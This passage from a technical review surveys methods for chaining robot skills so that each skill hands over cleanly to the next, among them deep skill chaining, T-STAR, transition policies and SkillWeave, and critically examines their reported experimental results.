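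An error in the other direction does less harm to the handoff. If the classifier accepts only positions from 7 metres onwards, the middle skill has to travel one metre further, and docking still works. But if the robot is allowed to try docking only from accepted positions during learning, it never finds out that docking also works from 6.5 metres.

### Deep skill chaining

*Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) extended the method to neural networks and continuous actions. The agent starts with only single actions. After it has reached the goal a set number of times, it fits a classifier around the last states of the successful runs. It then runs the new skill, adds successes and timeouts to the training data, and refits the classifier. After a fixed number of episodes it freezes the classifier, and the region the classifier accepts becomes the next skill's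 target. At each handoff, a higher-level policy chooses from the skills whose classifiers accept the current state.

In one of the five simulated tasks, an agent had to fetch a key and take it to a lock in another room. It received no reward for picking up the key, yet it learned a chain in which two skills led to the key's room and a third picked up the key and carried it to the lock's room. The learned initiation sets depended on whether the agent had the key, which was possible because Bagaria and Konidaris included this variable in the classifiers' inputs along with the agent's position. They chose these inputs by hand for each task. A classifier that used only position could not distinguish states with the key from states without it, just as a kitchen robot's classifier would classify a blocked push as possible if its inputs omitted the drawer.

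Deep skill chaining earned more reward than a single policy without skills on all five tasks. It also outperformed Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which gives a lower-level policy a series of subgoals, on four of the tasks, and performed about as well on the key task.

Building backwards has a practical drawback, because the agent must reach the goal by other means before it can learn the first skill. This was hard for the simulated four-legged "ant" robot, which had to learn to walk as well as find its way through a maze, so Bagaria and Konidaris started it at random places throughout the maze for the first 30 episodes. This would be harder to do with a real robot.

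### Initiation sets that move during learning

A skill's initiation set depends on its policy, so it changes as the policy learns. If the docking region shrinks, the middle skill's target changes. The middle skill's policy may no longer reach that target, which would shrink its own region and change the target of the skill before it. *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Senthil et al., 2021) identifies this as the main difficulty in learning skills that can follow one another. Freezing the classifiers early, as in the 2020 method, stops these changes but can leave the agent with poor estimates of the initiation sets.

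They also explain why the regions tend to shrink. The agent runs a skill only from states that its classifier accepts. A success confirms the classifier's prediction and hardly moves the boundary, while a failure can pull the boundary inwards. The agent no longer tries the skill from states outside the boundary, even if the improved policy would now succeed from them.

Their remedy uses two classifiers for each skill. An optimistic classifier determines whether the agent may run the skill, so the agent keeps trying it from uncertain states. A pessimistic classifier covers only states from which success is very likely, and the preceding skill aims for this smaller region. In the corridor, the robot might try docking from 5.5 metres while the middle skill aims for 7. As the agent collects more results, the two regions should converge on the true initiation set.

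The 2021 method also trains each policy to reach any target state it receives. When the next skill's region changes, the agent can choose a new target without learning a new policy. It picks targets from states where the next skill has already succeeded, which keeps handoffs away from the region's uncertain edge. This can be inefficient. In one task, the ant chose reliable states beyond the goal and overshot it. A version that took account of the whole route chose states between the ant and the goal.

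In a U-shaped maze, each addition raised the estimated probability that the whole chain would run without a failure. This estimate multiplies the skills' success rates over all their executions, so it is closer to the usual product than to the exact one. It stayed low, partly because it does not count recoveries, in which the agent chooses another skill after a failure. In navigation tests, the improved method learned to solve the U-shaped maze and two others. The 2020 method had some success in the U-shaped maze but never reached the goal in the other two.

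### Predicting success as the policy improves

Even with two classifiers, a state from which the skill failed early in training keeps its negative label after the policy has improved. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo et al., 2023) addresses this with an initiation value function *V*(*s*), which estimates the probability that the *current* policy will succeed from state *s*. The estimated initiation set contains the states where *V*(*s*) exceeds a threshold. *LISPR* (2020) had already used value functions similarly to predict success.

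The agent learns *V* by moving its estimate for each state towards its estimate for the next state, and towards 1 when the skill reaches its target. If a run of the docking skill passes through a state from which other runs have succeeded and then fails, a plain classifier marks the whole path as a failure. The value function can still assign higher values to the earlier states because they led to that state.

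A second version keeps the classifier but weights each example by how well it fits the current policy. Successes get weight *V*(*s*) and failures get weight 1 − *V*(*s*). If the policy has improved so that *V*(*s*) is now 0.9, an old failure from *s* gets weight of only 0.1.

Both versions also add a bonus to *V*(*s*) for states the agent has rarely tried or where its success rate is changing. This lets the skill run from states where it may soon improve, even if it would probably fail now. The bonus helps the skill learn, but an engineer would not want it in a finished robot's readiness check.

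The team tested the estimates by running skills from many start states in a four-room grid and on the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They measured both the classifiers' accuracy and the size of the true initiation sets, because a classifier that rejects every state can be perfectly accurate for a skill that never works. Both new versions produced more accurate estimates and skills that worked from more states. The ordinary classifier became less accurate over time because the policy improved while the estimated region stayed small.

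They also had a simulated arm learn which grasps would let it open a door, flip a lever or move a slider. Each task had 250 possible start poses. Choosing poses at random worked nearly as well as the new methods on the door, where most grasps were suitable. On the lever and the slider, only the weighted classifier consistently produced policies that succeeded more than half the time.

Finally, they used the new estimates in skill chaining for the ant in a medium-sized maze, giving the classifiers all 30 state variables. The earlier version of skill chaining had solved this maze when its classifiers used only the ant's position, but failed with the full state. Both new versions solved it reliably with the full state. Being able to use the full state matters for robots in homes, where engineers may not know in advance which variables determine whether a skill can start.

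### Stopping for return

The option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, instead adjusts all the skills and their termination conditions together to increase the expected return on the whole task. A skill becomes more likely to stop in a state where switching to another skill has a higher expected return than continuing.

This takes some account of the next skill, because if every other skill would fail from the current state, switching has a low value and the current skill learns to continue. But the method does not give the skills separate regions or require one skill to end where a particular other skill can start. In the corridor, a single skill that drove all the way to the charger would earn as much as three skills that shared the journey. Abdulhai, Kim and colleagues, in *Context-Specific Representation Abstraction for Deep Option Learning*, argue that the option-critic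 fails to divide a problem into simpler ones because each skill has to consider the entire state space.

Bagaria and Konidaris compared deep skill chaining with a version of the option-critic for continuous actions. Skill chaining did better overall on all five tasks, although the option-critic learned faster at first on two of them. The methods also differed in how they explored and how many skills they could create, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the termination rule. Unlike skill chaining, the option-critic can also work on tasks without a definite goal state, such as running as fast as possible, because it does not need a goal region to begin from.

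### Choosing end states for the whole remaining task

A skill can end in a state that suits the next skill but causes trouble later. In *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) study a training exercise in which one robot arm picks up a small block and hands it to a second arm, which places it on a peg. The angle at which the first arm holds the block can affect the placement two skills later. The researchers therefore argue that matching each skill's end states to the next skill's start states is not enough.

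For example, suppose that with one grip the handover succeeds 95% of the time, but the placement then succeeds only 60% of the time. With another grip, both succeed 90% of the time. The first grip is better for the handover, but the whole task succeeds only 57% of the time with it, compared with 81% with the second.

Skill chaining with exact initiation sets and a 90% threshold would also reject the first grip, because it would count the handover as successful only if it ended in a state from which placement worked at least 90% of the time. The objection applies more strongly to methods that train skills with separate success criteria and then match them one pair at a time, such as the terminal state regularization used for furniture assembly. Skill chaining can still miss the best end state, because the threshold treats a 90% chance of success the same as a 99% chance.

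Huang and colleagues train each skill from 200 scripted demonstrations and its own practice. Each skill learns to reach whatever subgoal it receives, such as a position for the block and the gripper. They then freeze the skills and train a chaining policy to choose the subgoals. The only reward is 1 for completing the whole task. A value function learns to predict the probability of completion from the state at each handoff, and the chaining policy learns to choose subgoals that lead to high-value states.

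In simulation, the method completed the block transfer in 85.2% of attempts. It succeeded in 81.8% on a similar task that also required rotating the object, and in 57.1% on a four-skill task with a sliding panel. A method that matched adjacent skills succeeded in 67.7%, 65.3% and 45.4% of attempts on the same three tasks. The team had adapted that method from terminal state regularization because the original implementation made no progress on these tasks.

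The team also changed only the way their own method evaluated end states, which gives a more direct test of the argument:

| What the value function predicts | Block transfer | Transfer with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a single subtask | 61.4% | 60.3% |
| A match at the next handoff | 66.2% | 64.1% |
| A match at every later handoff | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Success of the whole task | 85.2% | 81.8% |

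Looking beyond the next handoff raised success by 10 and 13 percentage points. Predicting task success directly added another 9 points on the block transfer and 4 on the task with rotation, but this further gain is less certain because it is only about as large as the variation across the five training runs.

On a real surgical robot, the block transfer succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. The team generated the movements in simulation and then ran them on the robot, so the trials test whether the planned movements work on real hardware, but not whether the chaining policy can choose good subgoals from the states a real robot reaches.

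The value function is also specific to the task that follows. If the second arm had to drop the block into a tray, the block's angle might no longer matter, and a different grip might be best. The skills could stay frozen, but the chaining policy would need retraining.

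## Furniture assembly: training each skill on the states its predecessor leaves

In skill chaining, a skill has to end in a state from which the next one already works. Engineers can instead accept the states in which a skill ends and train the next skill to start from them. In *Learning to dress*, Clegg, Yu and colleagues (2018) introduced a method of this kind, called policy sequencing, and used it to animate a person putting on a T-shirt and a jacket and to simulate a robot helping someone into a sleeve. The team found they had to split each task into subtasks, such as grasping the edge of a shirt or pulling on a sleeve, and train a separate policy for each.

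Policy sequencing works forwards through the chain. After training every skill separately, the engineer runs the first skill, records its end states, and continues training the second skill from them. The retrained second skill then produces start states for the third, and so on. This resembles forward training and DAgger, except that in DAgger the new training states come from the policy being trained. If it works perfectly, the validated start distribution *D* matches the handoff distribution *H*, and the isolated success rate equals the chained one.

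### Skills whose conditions match but whose states do not

Meehan, Rademacher and colleagues (2024), in *Composing Option Sequences by Adaptation*, tested how much this retraining matters. They trained five skills for a simulated arm: reach for a cup, grasp it, lift it, carry it and place it. By design, each skill's termination condition was identical to the next skill's declared initiation set. Even so, reaching followed by grasping never succeeded, only grasping followed by lifting succeeded more than half the time, and no sequence of more than three skills reached a 5% success rate.

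The team's explanation is that a skill ends in only a small part of the region its termination condition allows, while the next skill's training started in a different small part. When they plotted the gripper's position and orientation at the end of reaching and at the start of grasping, the two groups of points did not match.

They then compared ways of closing the gap. One retrained the later skill from the earlier skill's end states, as in policy sequencing. The others retrained the earlier skill to end at a typical start pose of the later one, either the pose nearest the centre of its training starts or the pose where those starts were densest. For most pairs of skills, retraining the earlier skill worked at least as well as retraining the later one. On the full sequence of five skills, retraining the later skills worked best and usually needed the least training.

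The experiment required the gripper to finish almost exactly at a single chosen pose, which is harder than finishing anywhere the next skill can start. These results therefore do not rule out other ways of changing where a skill ends.

### Why a wider start region can cause trouble later

Policy sequencing enlarges each skill's initiation set. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) object in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that starting a skill from more varied states also tends to make its end states more varied. The next skill then has to cover this larger termination set, which makes its own end states more varied in turn.

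Suppose a robot attaches table legs one at a time while the remaining legs lie loose on the workbench, at first within 2 cm of their standard positions. If each skill doubles this distance, the second skill has to handle legs up to 4 cm out of place, the third 8 cm and the fourth 16 cm. Retraining might succeed for the second skill but be impractical for the fourth.

The spread does not have to grow, since a skill that pushes a peg into a hole leaves the peg in the same place wherever it started. But the skill doesn't correct the positions of objects it isn't handling, and it may knock them further out of place. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks like furniture assembly, where later skills need parts that earlier skills can disturb.

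### Rewarding a skill for ending well

Lee and colleagues' method, T-STAR, retrains each skill from its predecessor's end states and rewards it for ending in states that suit its successor. To judge those states, T-STAR trains a neural network for each skill, called an initiation-set discriminator, to output 1 for states from which the skill has started and succeeded, and 0 for states in which the previous skill ends.

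Let *g*(*s*) be the discriminator's output, *a*(*s*) the density of the next skill's successful start states, and *h*(*s*) the density of the current skill's end states. Training minimises the average of [*g*(*s*) − 1]² over the successful starts plus the average of *g*(*s*)² over the end states. Each state therefore contributes

*a*(*s*) [*g*(*s*) − 1]² + *h*(*s*) *g*(*s*)²,

which is smallest when *g*(*s*) = *a*(*s*) / [*a*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)].

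To see what this rewards, suppose that the next skill takes all its start states from the current skill's end states. Its successful starts then have density *a*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) *h*(*s*) / *P*, where *p*(*s*) is its probability of success from *s* and *P* is its average success rate. Substituting this gives

*g*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) / [*p*(*s*) + *P*].

If the next skill succeeds half the time on average, an end state from which it succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one from which it succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.17. The score rises steadily with the chance of success, whereas skill chaining only checks whether that chance exceeds a threshold. The formula is only approximate, because T-STAR also uses some of the simulator's prepared start states, which raises the score of end states that resemble them, and because the stored states include some from earlier versions of the skills.

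A skill's total reward is a weighted sum of the reward for progress on its subtask, a reward for moving like the demonstrations, and the score *g*(*s*) of its final state. The skill receives the final-state score only if it has completed its subtask, so leaving the workbench tidy without attaching the leg earns no reward for the final state.

Training begins with each skill alone. The method then goes through the skills in order, many times, and does the following for each:

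1. It starts the skill from a prepared state or from a stored end state of the previous skill.
2. If the run succeeds, it stores the start state and the end state.
3. It updates the skill's discriminator with the stored states.
4. It updates the skill's policy, using the next skill's discriminator to score the end state.

The score depends only on the next handoff, so Huang and colleagues' objection still applies. An end state that suits the next skill may cause a failure later in the chain.

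### The table and the chair

Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR on two simulated IKEA items, each with four subtasks. For the Lack table, a robot arm attaches four legs to the table top. For the Ingolf chair, it attaches two supports and the front legs to the seat, then fixes the seat to the back without a collision. When the subtasks were trained separately, the parts started within 2 cm and 3 degrees of their standard positions. The team recorded 200 scripted demonstrations for each part.

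T-STAR and policy sequencing used the same amount of training, up to 25 million steps for each skill and another 100 million for fitting the skills together. The results are averages over 200 test episodes and five training runs with different random seeds. Each attached part adds 0.25 to the progress score.

| Method | Table: mean progress | Table: fully assembled | Chair: mean progress | Chair: fully assembled |
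|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single policy for the whole task | 0.21 | not given | 0.22 | not given |
| Policy sequencing | 0.63 | 59% | 0.77 | 0% |
| T-STAR | 0.90 | 87% | 0.89 | 56% |

A run that does not finish the chair has progress of at most 0.75. With T-STAR, 56% of runs finished, so mean progress can reach 0.89 only if nearly all the rest attached three parts and failed on the last. The first three skills therefore almost always succeeded, and the fourth had a chained success rate of about 56%.

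Policy sequencing also learned the chair's first three subtasks but not the fourth, as expected from the objection about growing termination sets. Its mean progress of 0.77 does not quite fit with 0% of runs finishing, since mean progress could then be at most 0.75. A mean of 0.77 requires at least 8% of runs to finish. The 0% may come from a different set of runs. Either way, the gap to 56% is large.

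The table is weaker evidence about handoffs. With policy sequencing, 41% of runs failed, and their progress must have averaged only about 0.1 to bring the overall mean down to 0.63. That is less than half a leg per run, so most of these runs failed on the first leg, before any handoff. This assumes that the failure rate and mean progress describe the same runs, which is uncertain given the chair's results. Still, we can't simply credit better handoffs for the rise in success rate from 59% to 87%.

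To see how the end states spread, Lee and colleagues also collected 300 end states of the chair's third skill at each of four points in training and plotted the parts' positions and orientations, reduced to two dimensions. During this part of training, both methods learned to handle most of the states left by the second skill. The third skill's end states spread out in one direction and then the other with policy sequencing, but stayed together and even contracted with T-STAR. The plots cover only one skill on one item, but that skill comes just before the one that policy sequencing could not learn.

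The task was easier than household work in several ways. The subtasks came in a fixed order, and the simulator signaled when each one was complete. It also gave the policies the exact position and orientation of every part, so there were no unfamiliar camera images. The robot re-homed its arm after each part, so differences at the handoff were mainly in the parts. Those differences were still enough to make the fourth skill fail under policy sequencing.

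### Adjusting both sides of the handoff

*SCaR* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extends T-STAR in two ways. During training, it adjusts the balance between the task reward and the imitation reward according to how well the robot is following the demonstrations. It also applies the discriminator in both directions, drawing a skill's end states towards its successor's start states and vice versa. A skill does not control where it starts, so the added direction can only help by encouraging the skill to succeed from states near its predecessor's end states.

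SCaR achieved mean progress of 0.97 on the Lack table and 0.95 on the Ingolf chair. Since a failed run has progress of at most 0.75, at least 88% of the tables and 80% of the chairs must have been complete. T-STAR completed only 56% of the chairs. But the SCaR paper's T-STAR results for both items match the 2021 results exactly, including their variation between training runs. The SCaR team may have copied them instead of repeating the experiment, in which case differences in training could explain part of the gain.

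Across six furniture items, mean progress was 0.85 for T-STAR and 0.94 for SCaR. SCaR scored 0.91 without the adjustable reward balance and 0.88 with only T-STAR's one-way discriminator. Both of SCaR's changes seem to help, but only the discriminator targets handoffs, so some of the improvement comes from better training of the separate skills.

The team also disturbed the robot between subtasks. On a chair with two supports, they applied a force to the arm so that it shifted the chair back before the robot attached the second support. Mean progress fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for SCaR, from 0.90 to 0.60 for T-STAR and from 0.82 to 0.51 for policy sequencing. T-STAR lost about as much as policy sequencing, although it controls where its skills end. Keeping end states close together reduces the variation that the skills cause, but it doesn't prepare the next skill for a chair that something else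 has moved.

### Retesting the later skills in order

Retraining a skill changes the states in which it ends, so earlier tests of the skills that follow it may no longer apply, even if those skills haven't changed.

For example, suppose that the second skill in an assembly succeeds in 80% of runs and the third succeeds in 90% of those, so 72% of runs get past both. After retraining, the second skill succeeds in another 15% of runs, in which a leg lies far from its usual place. The third skill succeeds in only 20% of these. Now 75% of runs get past both skills, but the third skill's chained success rate has fallen from 90% to 79%. An engineer who kept the old 90% figure would predict that 86% of runs get past both.

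In this example the chain still improves, because the second skill behaves as before in the runs it already completed. But retraining can change the skill's movements in those runs. If it now leaves the other legs in worse positions, the success rate of the whole chain can fall even though the second skill has improved.

The tests therefore have to follow the order of the chain. After retraining the second skill of four, the engineer can keep the first skill's results, provided that skill has not changed. The second skill needs testing from the first's end states, the third from the second's new end states, and the fourth from the third's. Meehan and colleagues point out that once one skill has new end states, every later skill may also need retraining, including those that previously worked well together.

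Methods that adjust skills in both directions make the chain harder to test. In T-STAR, a change in the third skill's discriminator changes the reward for the second skill, whose new end states then affect the third skill's training. Test results from partway through training therefore don't describe the final chain, and the engineer has to freeze all the skills before testing them in order.

### Starting from stored successes

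Nouri and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by training each skill fully before starting the next. They run the finished skill 500 times and save the complete simulator state at the moment each run succeeds. The next skill begins every training episode from a state drawn at random from this pool. Because the earlier skill does not change again, the pool stays up to date.

Even a complete simulator state doesn't include the target pose kept by the software that controls the arm, so the team had to reset this pose to match each stored state. Otherwise the arm could make a brief unwanted movement at the start of the episode, which sometimes disrupted training. Restoring thousands of exact states is possible only in simulation. On a real robot, someone would have to run the earlier skills again before each training episode.

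The chain of reaching, grasping and lifting had only a small drop in success at its handoffs, but its 85.8% success rate was below the 91.4% average for a single policy trained on the full task. Training the single policy was less dependable, because one of its fifteen runs produced a policy that never succeeded, while the worst chain succeeded two thirds of the time. The chain also needed about a third less training.

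The team then added a fourth skill that places the cube on top of another. They froze the first three skills and trained the placing skill from states in which lifting had succeeded. The first three skills succeeded in 385 of 450 runs, and placing succeeded in 322 of those 385, or 83.6%. The robot therefore stacked the cubes in 71.6% of all runs. Adding a skill at the end is the easiest case to test, since no later skill depends on it.

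Placing accounted for 63 of the 128 failures, and in 46 of these it ran out of time. The paper gives no success rate for placing on its own, so the results do not show whether the handoff or the skill itself caused these failures.

A separate navigation experiment shows that covering the handoff states may not be enough. An agent moved through a grid of four rooms, using one skill to travel within a room and another to cross a doorway. The positions where each skill ended were known from the layout, so the team could include them all among the next skill's training starts. The agent still reached its goal in only 55.5% of runs in new layouts, compared with 2% for a single policy.

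### Overlapping the training data

When demonstrations cover the whole task, imitation learning allows an approach that takes less effort. Engineers usually cut each demonstration into segments and train one skill on each. In *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language-model agent choose the cuts and make neighbouring segments overlap, so each skill also trains on the end of the previous skill and the start of the next. If one skill grasps a block and the next carries it to a drawer, the carrying skill also learns from the last moments of the grasp. It can then take over slightly early without starting from an unfamiliar state.

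The overlap requires no additional demonstrations, but it covers only the handoff states in the existing demonstrations. If the learned grasping skill leaves the block tilted in a way the demonstrator never did, the overlap contains no example of what to do. Policy sequencing and stored successes cover such states because they use the end states of the learned skill.

Jiang and colleagues tested their system on five simulated tasks, with twelve demonstrations of each. The system had several policies for each skill and chose among them as the task progressed. When objects were outside the positions shown in the demonstrations, it completed 20 of 40 runs, compared with 4 of 40 for a single policy trained on the whole task. It completed 37 of 40 runs that began partway through a task or ended early, and 8 of 16 that required new combinations of skills.

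The main experiments include no version without overlapping segments, so they do not show how much the overlap helped. Overlap alone was clearly not enough. When a fixed rule replaced the agent and ran the same policies in the demonstrated order, the robot completed only 9 of the 40 runs with moved objects. Many of the full system's failures followed a dropped object or a drawer pushed shut, and the demonstrations never showed how to recover from either.

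In the same study, testing policies in isolation led to a worse choice on one task. Before freezing the policies, the agent tested each one from the demonstrated start states of its skill and wrote a report on the results. On a task where the robot had to uncover a peg and insert it, the report led the agent to reject a policy that worked well in the chain and choose one that did not. The robot succeeded in all eight runs without these tests and in only one of eight with them. The version with tests also had an additional policy for each skill, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. On the other four tasks combined, the robot completed 19 of 32 runs with the tests and 13 of 32 without them.

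## Bridging policies and steering: moving the robot to a state the next skill knows

Engineers cannot always retrain a skill on the states its predecessor leaves. They may have only a frozen policy, or they may want to keep the skill exactly as they tested it. They can instead correct the robot's state with a short movement before the next skill starts. If this movement seldom fails, it can reduce the share of handoffs in which the next skill starts from an untested state.

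### A short policy between two fixed skills

Two years before T-STAR, *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning a separate policy for this movement. A fixed rule chooses the next skill. That skill's transition policy then moves the robot for at most 100 steps, choosing when to stop, and the skill runs as usual. Each skill has one transition policy, which has to work from the end states of every skill that might come before it.

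A transition policy has very little to learn from under the obvious reward, which is 1 if the next skill succeeds and 0 if it fails. If random movements reach a suitable state once in a hundred attempts, the other 99 all get 0, including those that came close. Even for the successful attempt, the reward doesn't indicate which actions helped.

Lee and colleagues therefore train a second network, the proximity predictor, to estimate how close a state is to the next skill's initiation set. If the next skill succeeds, the last state of the transition is labeled 1, and each earlier state gets 0.95 times the label of the state after it, so a state 20 steps from the end gets about 0.36. If the next skill fails, every state in the transition gets 0. The predictor *P* learns to reproduce these labels from the state alone.

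The transition policy earns the increase *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *P*(*s*ₜ) at every step, plus *P*(*s*_T) for its final state *s*_T. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the increases add up to *P*(*s*_T) − *P*(*s*₀), and the total reward is

2*P*(*s*_T) − *P*(*s*₀).

The policy does not control its first state *s*₀, so the total still depends only on where it ends. But the policy now gets feedback after each action on whether it is getting closer.

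Training the predictor and the policy together corrects some of the predictor's mistakes. At first the predictor gives high scores to unfamiliar states, so the policy moves the robot into them. When the next skill fails from those states, training adds them to the failure data and their scores fall. In one task, the average transition grew to about 55 steps during this exploration and then shortened.

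### Six tasks for an arm and a walker

The team tested the method in simulation with a robot arm and a two-legged walker. The arm had to pick up a box five times, catch a thrown box five times, or toss a box and hit it at a target. The walker had to patrol between two points, jump five hurdles, or get past five obstacles by jumping over some and crawling under others. The table shows the average number of successes over 50 runs with each of three random seeds.

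| Task | Maximum | No transition policy | Rewarded only for the next skill's success | Rewarded for proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.84 |
| Catching | 5 | 1.00 | 4.87 | 4.97 |
| Toss and hit | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Patrol | not given | 1.02 | 1.69 | 3.33 |
| Hurdles | 5 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 3.14 |
| Obstacle course | 5 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.90 |

The picking-up task repeats the same skill. Without a transition policy, the arm almost always picked up the first box but almost never the second, because it finished the first in a pose from which the skill could not start again. So even a reliable skill may end outside its own initiation set. With the proximity reward, the arm picked up an average of 4.84 of the five boxes, which corresponds to a success rate of about 99% per box if the rate is the same for all five and a failure ends the run.

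The simple success reward was enough for catching because catching works from many poses, so random movements often led to success. Hitting was much less forgiving, and only 11% of tosses ended in a state from which it worked. For hitting, the transition policy trained with the simple reward did well early in training and then collapsed. It responded to failures with longer and longer movements until it hardly ever earned a reward. Its final success rate was lower than the arm's without a transition policy.

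The walker's results leave more room for improvement. It cleared an average of 1.90 obstacles out of five, which on the same assumptions corresponds to a success rate of about 70% per obstacle. A single policy trained on the whole task also cleared more hurdles (4.13) than the chain did. However, it learned from a carefully designed reward with eight components, while the transition policies needed only a signal of whether each skill had succeeded.

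The method needs random exploration to find at least some successful transitions. The team made this easier by giving the predictor examples of good start states from earlier runs of each skill. All the policies also received the simulator's exact measurements instead of camera images.

### Imitating the next skill

Byun and Perrault (2021), in *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks*, train the transition policy without using the next skill's success at all. The policy learns to move as the next skill would move at that point in the task. For the walker approaching a hurdle, the method works as follows:

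1. The designer chooses a stretch where the transition should happen, from 4 metres to 3 metres before the hurdle.
2. The method records the states in which the walking skill enters this stretch, and how the jumping skill moves through it.
3. The transition policy starts from the walking skill's states, and a discriminator learns to tell its movements from the jumping skill's.
4. The transition policy earns a reward for movements that the discriminator mistakes for the jumping skill's.

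This reward trains the policy to reach states the jumping skill commonly visits, whereas the proximity predictor gives a high score to any state from which the jump has succeeded. These can differ because a state may be common in the jumping skill's own runs and still lead to a successful jump less often than nearby states.

Byun and Perrault therefore add another network that decides at each step whether to hand over to the next skill ("switch") or not ("stay"). After a switch, it receives a positive reward if the next skill succeeds and a negative one if it fails. This reward is also sparse, but the network has to learn only a yes-or-no decision, while the transition policy has to control every joint.

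They used the same six tasks:

| Task | No transition policy | Transition policy, fixed handover | Transition policy, learned handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 1.49 | 3.55 | 4.77 |
| Catching | 4.58 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| Toss and hit | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Patrol | 1.26 | 3.11 | 3.97 |
| Hurdles | 3.19 | 3.43 | 4.84 |
| Obstacle course | 0.41 | 2.44 | 3.72 |

The timing of the handover mattered most on the hurdles, where the transition policy alone added 0.24 and the learned handover added another 1.41. On the other tasks, the transition policy accounted for most of the improvement. Byun and Perrault did not test a learned handover without a transition policy, so it is unclear how much good timing alone would have helped.

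Byun and Perrault conclude that their method is about as good as the 2019 one for the arm and much better for the walker. The walker conclusion is less certain. Their figures for the 2019 method are identical to the published ones, so they probably copied them, and the results without any transition policy differ greatly between the two papers. On the hurdles, Lee and colleagues report 0.49 successes without a transition policy, while Byun and Perrault report 3.19, which is above the 3.14 that the 2019 method achieved with one. The skills or the set-up must have changed, which could explain part of the gap between the methods.

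The method also needs a separate transition policy for each ordered pair of skills. Ten skills that can follow each other in any order need 90 transition policies, compared with ten in the 2019 method. In return, each policy starts from a narrower range of states.

### Planning the bridge from demonstrations

Motion planning, which computes a collision-free path between two poses, can also provide the bridge. *LodeStar* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to produce training data. The system divides a few human demonstrations into object-handling skills and the transition motions between them. In simulation, it then repeatedly picks a random state from the end of one skill and another from the start of the next, and plans a path between them. After discarding paths that collide or miss their target, it trains a single policy on the rest. At each moment, this policy either makes a transition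 movement itself or passes control to one of the skills.

The team preferred this to planning on the real robot, which is slow, requires choosing a suitable target each time, and depends on knowing where everything is. A competing system that planned its transitions on the real robot often failed because it misjudged the positions of partly hidden objects.

In a task where a robot hand picks up a light bulb, turns it and screws it in, LodeStar succeeded in 10 of 20 real trials, and in 6 of 20 without the transition stage. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, although removing the stage also lowered success in simulation, from 74% to 62%. LodeStar also trains each skill in simulation from varied start states and with varied physical properties. Without this training, only 4 of 20 real trials succeeded.

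Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AtomBridge*, keep the policy frozen. They fine-tuned VLAs on separate laboratory tasks, such as opening a thermal cycler (a machine that heats and cools samples) and placing a plate of samples in it. The VLAs could do these tasks separately but failed when one followed another. AtomBridge steps in at each handoff:

1. A small image classifier decides whether the current task is complete. The system moves on after several positive results in a row, or when the time limit runs out.
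2. The system takes a demonstration of the next task and finds a robot state shortly before the robot first touches anything.
3. A language model plans a movement to that state and writes it as a short program of basic commands, which the system checks for collisions and other errors.
4. The robot carries out the movement, and the VLA starts the next task.

The team tested two VLAs on six simulated sequences of five or eight tasks, with 20 runs of each combination. No run completed its sequence without a bridge, but 58 of 240 did with AtomBridge. Completions ranged from 0 to 14 of the 20 runs per combination, so the bridge often made a sequence possible without making it reliable. On a real five-task sequence, success rose from 0% to 40% (four of ten trials).

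The team also tried using ordinary motion planning to move the robot to a start state chosen at random from the next task's demonstrations. This helped with some individual tasks but never completed a sequence. The choice of target may explain much of the difference from AtomBridge, which moves the robot to a point just before contact and so leaves little of the approach to the VLA. AtomBridge's advantage may therefore come partly from shortening the VLA's task, and not only from restoring a familiar start state.

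### Steering the previous skill in SkillWeave

In SkillWeave, Tamura and colleagues let the previous skill run normally until it is nearly finished, then choose among its proposed movements according to where the next skill's demonstrations began. This needs no separate bridging policy because a diffusion policy can propose many different movements from the same observation.

Before the robot runs, the team builds a collection for each skill from the first few states of all its demonstrations. Each state consists of the wrist's position and orientation and the angles of the arm and hand joints. The team rescales these quantities so that none dominates merely because of its units. The distance *d*(*s*) from a state *s* to a skill's collection is the average distance to its *K* nearest members.

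At the handoff, the system repeats the following steps:

1. It samples several action chunks from the previous skill's policy.
2. It predicts the robot's state at the end of each chunk.
3. It executes the chunk whose predicted end state has the smallest *d*.
4. It takes a new observation and checks whether *d* has fallen below a threshold. If so, the next skill takes control.

A limit on the number of steering steps prevents the system from searching forever.

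Every movement comes from the previous skill's own policy, which makes a wild movement less likely but limits which states steering can reach. If each sampled chunk independently has a probability *q* of ending close enough to the next skill's start states, the chance that at least one of *L* samples does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴸ. With *q* = 10% and *L* = 16, this is about 81%. If the previous skill would never move in the required direction, *q* is zero and extra samples do not help. Repeated steering can still make gradual progress, but only through movements the previous skill might have made anyway.

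The team tested SkillWeave on three tasks with a real arm and a four-fingered hand, using 100 demonstrations for each skill and 20 trials of each complete task:

| Task | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube and rotate it in the hand | 10% | 45% |
| Reach for a nut, unscrew it and put it in a container | 0% | 15% |
| Pick up a kettle, open its lid and put it down | 5% | 20% |
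| Average | 5% | 27% |

The average composition efficiency rose from 14% to 87%, so steering removed most of the measured loss at the handoffs. The skills themselves caused most of the remaining failures, since their isolated success rates implied an average success rate of only 30% for the complete tasks. On the cube task, the increase from two successes to nine is unlikely to be chance, but the increases on the other two tasks could be.

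The experiment also did not include a simpler correction for comparison, such as moving the hand directly to an average start pose. It therefore shows that correcting the robot's pose helped, but not that choosing among the previous skill's proposals was the best way to correct it.

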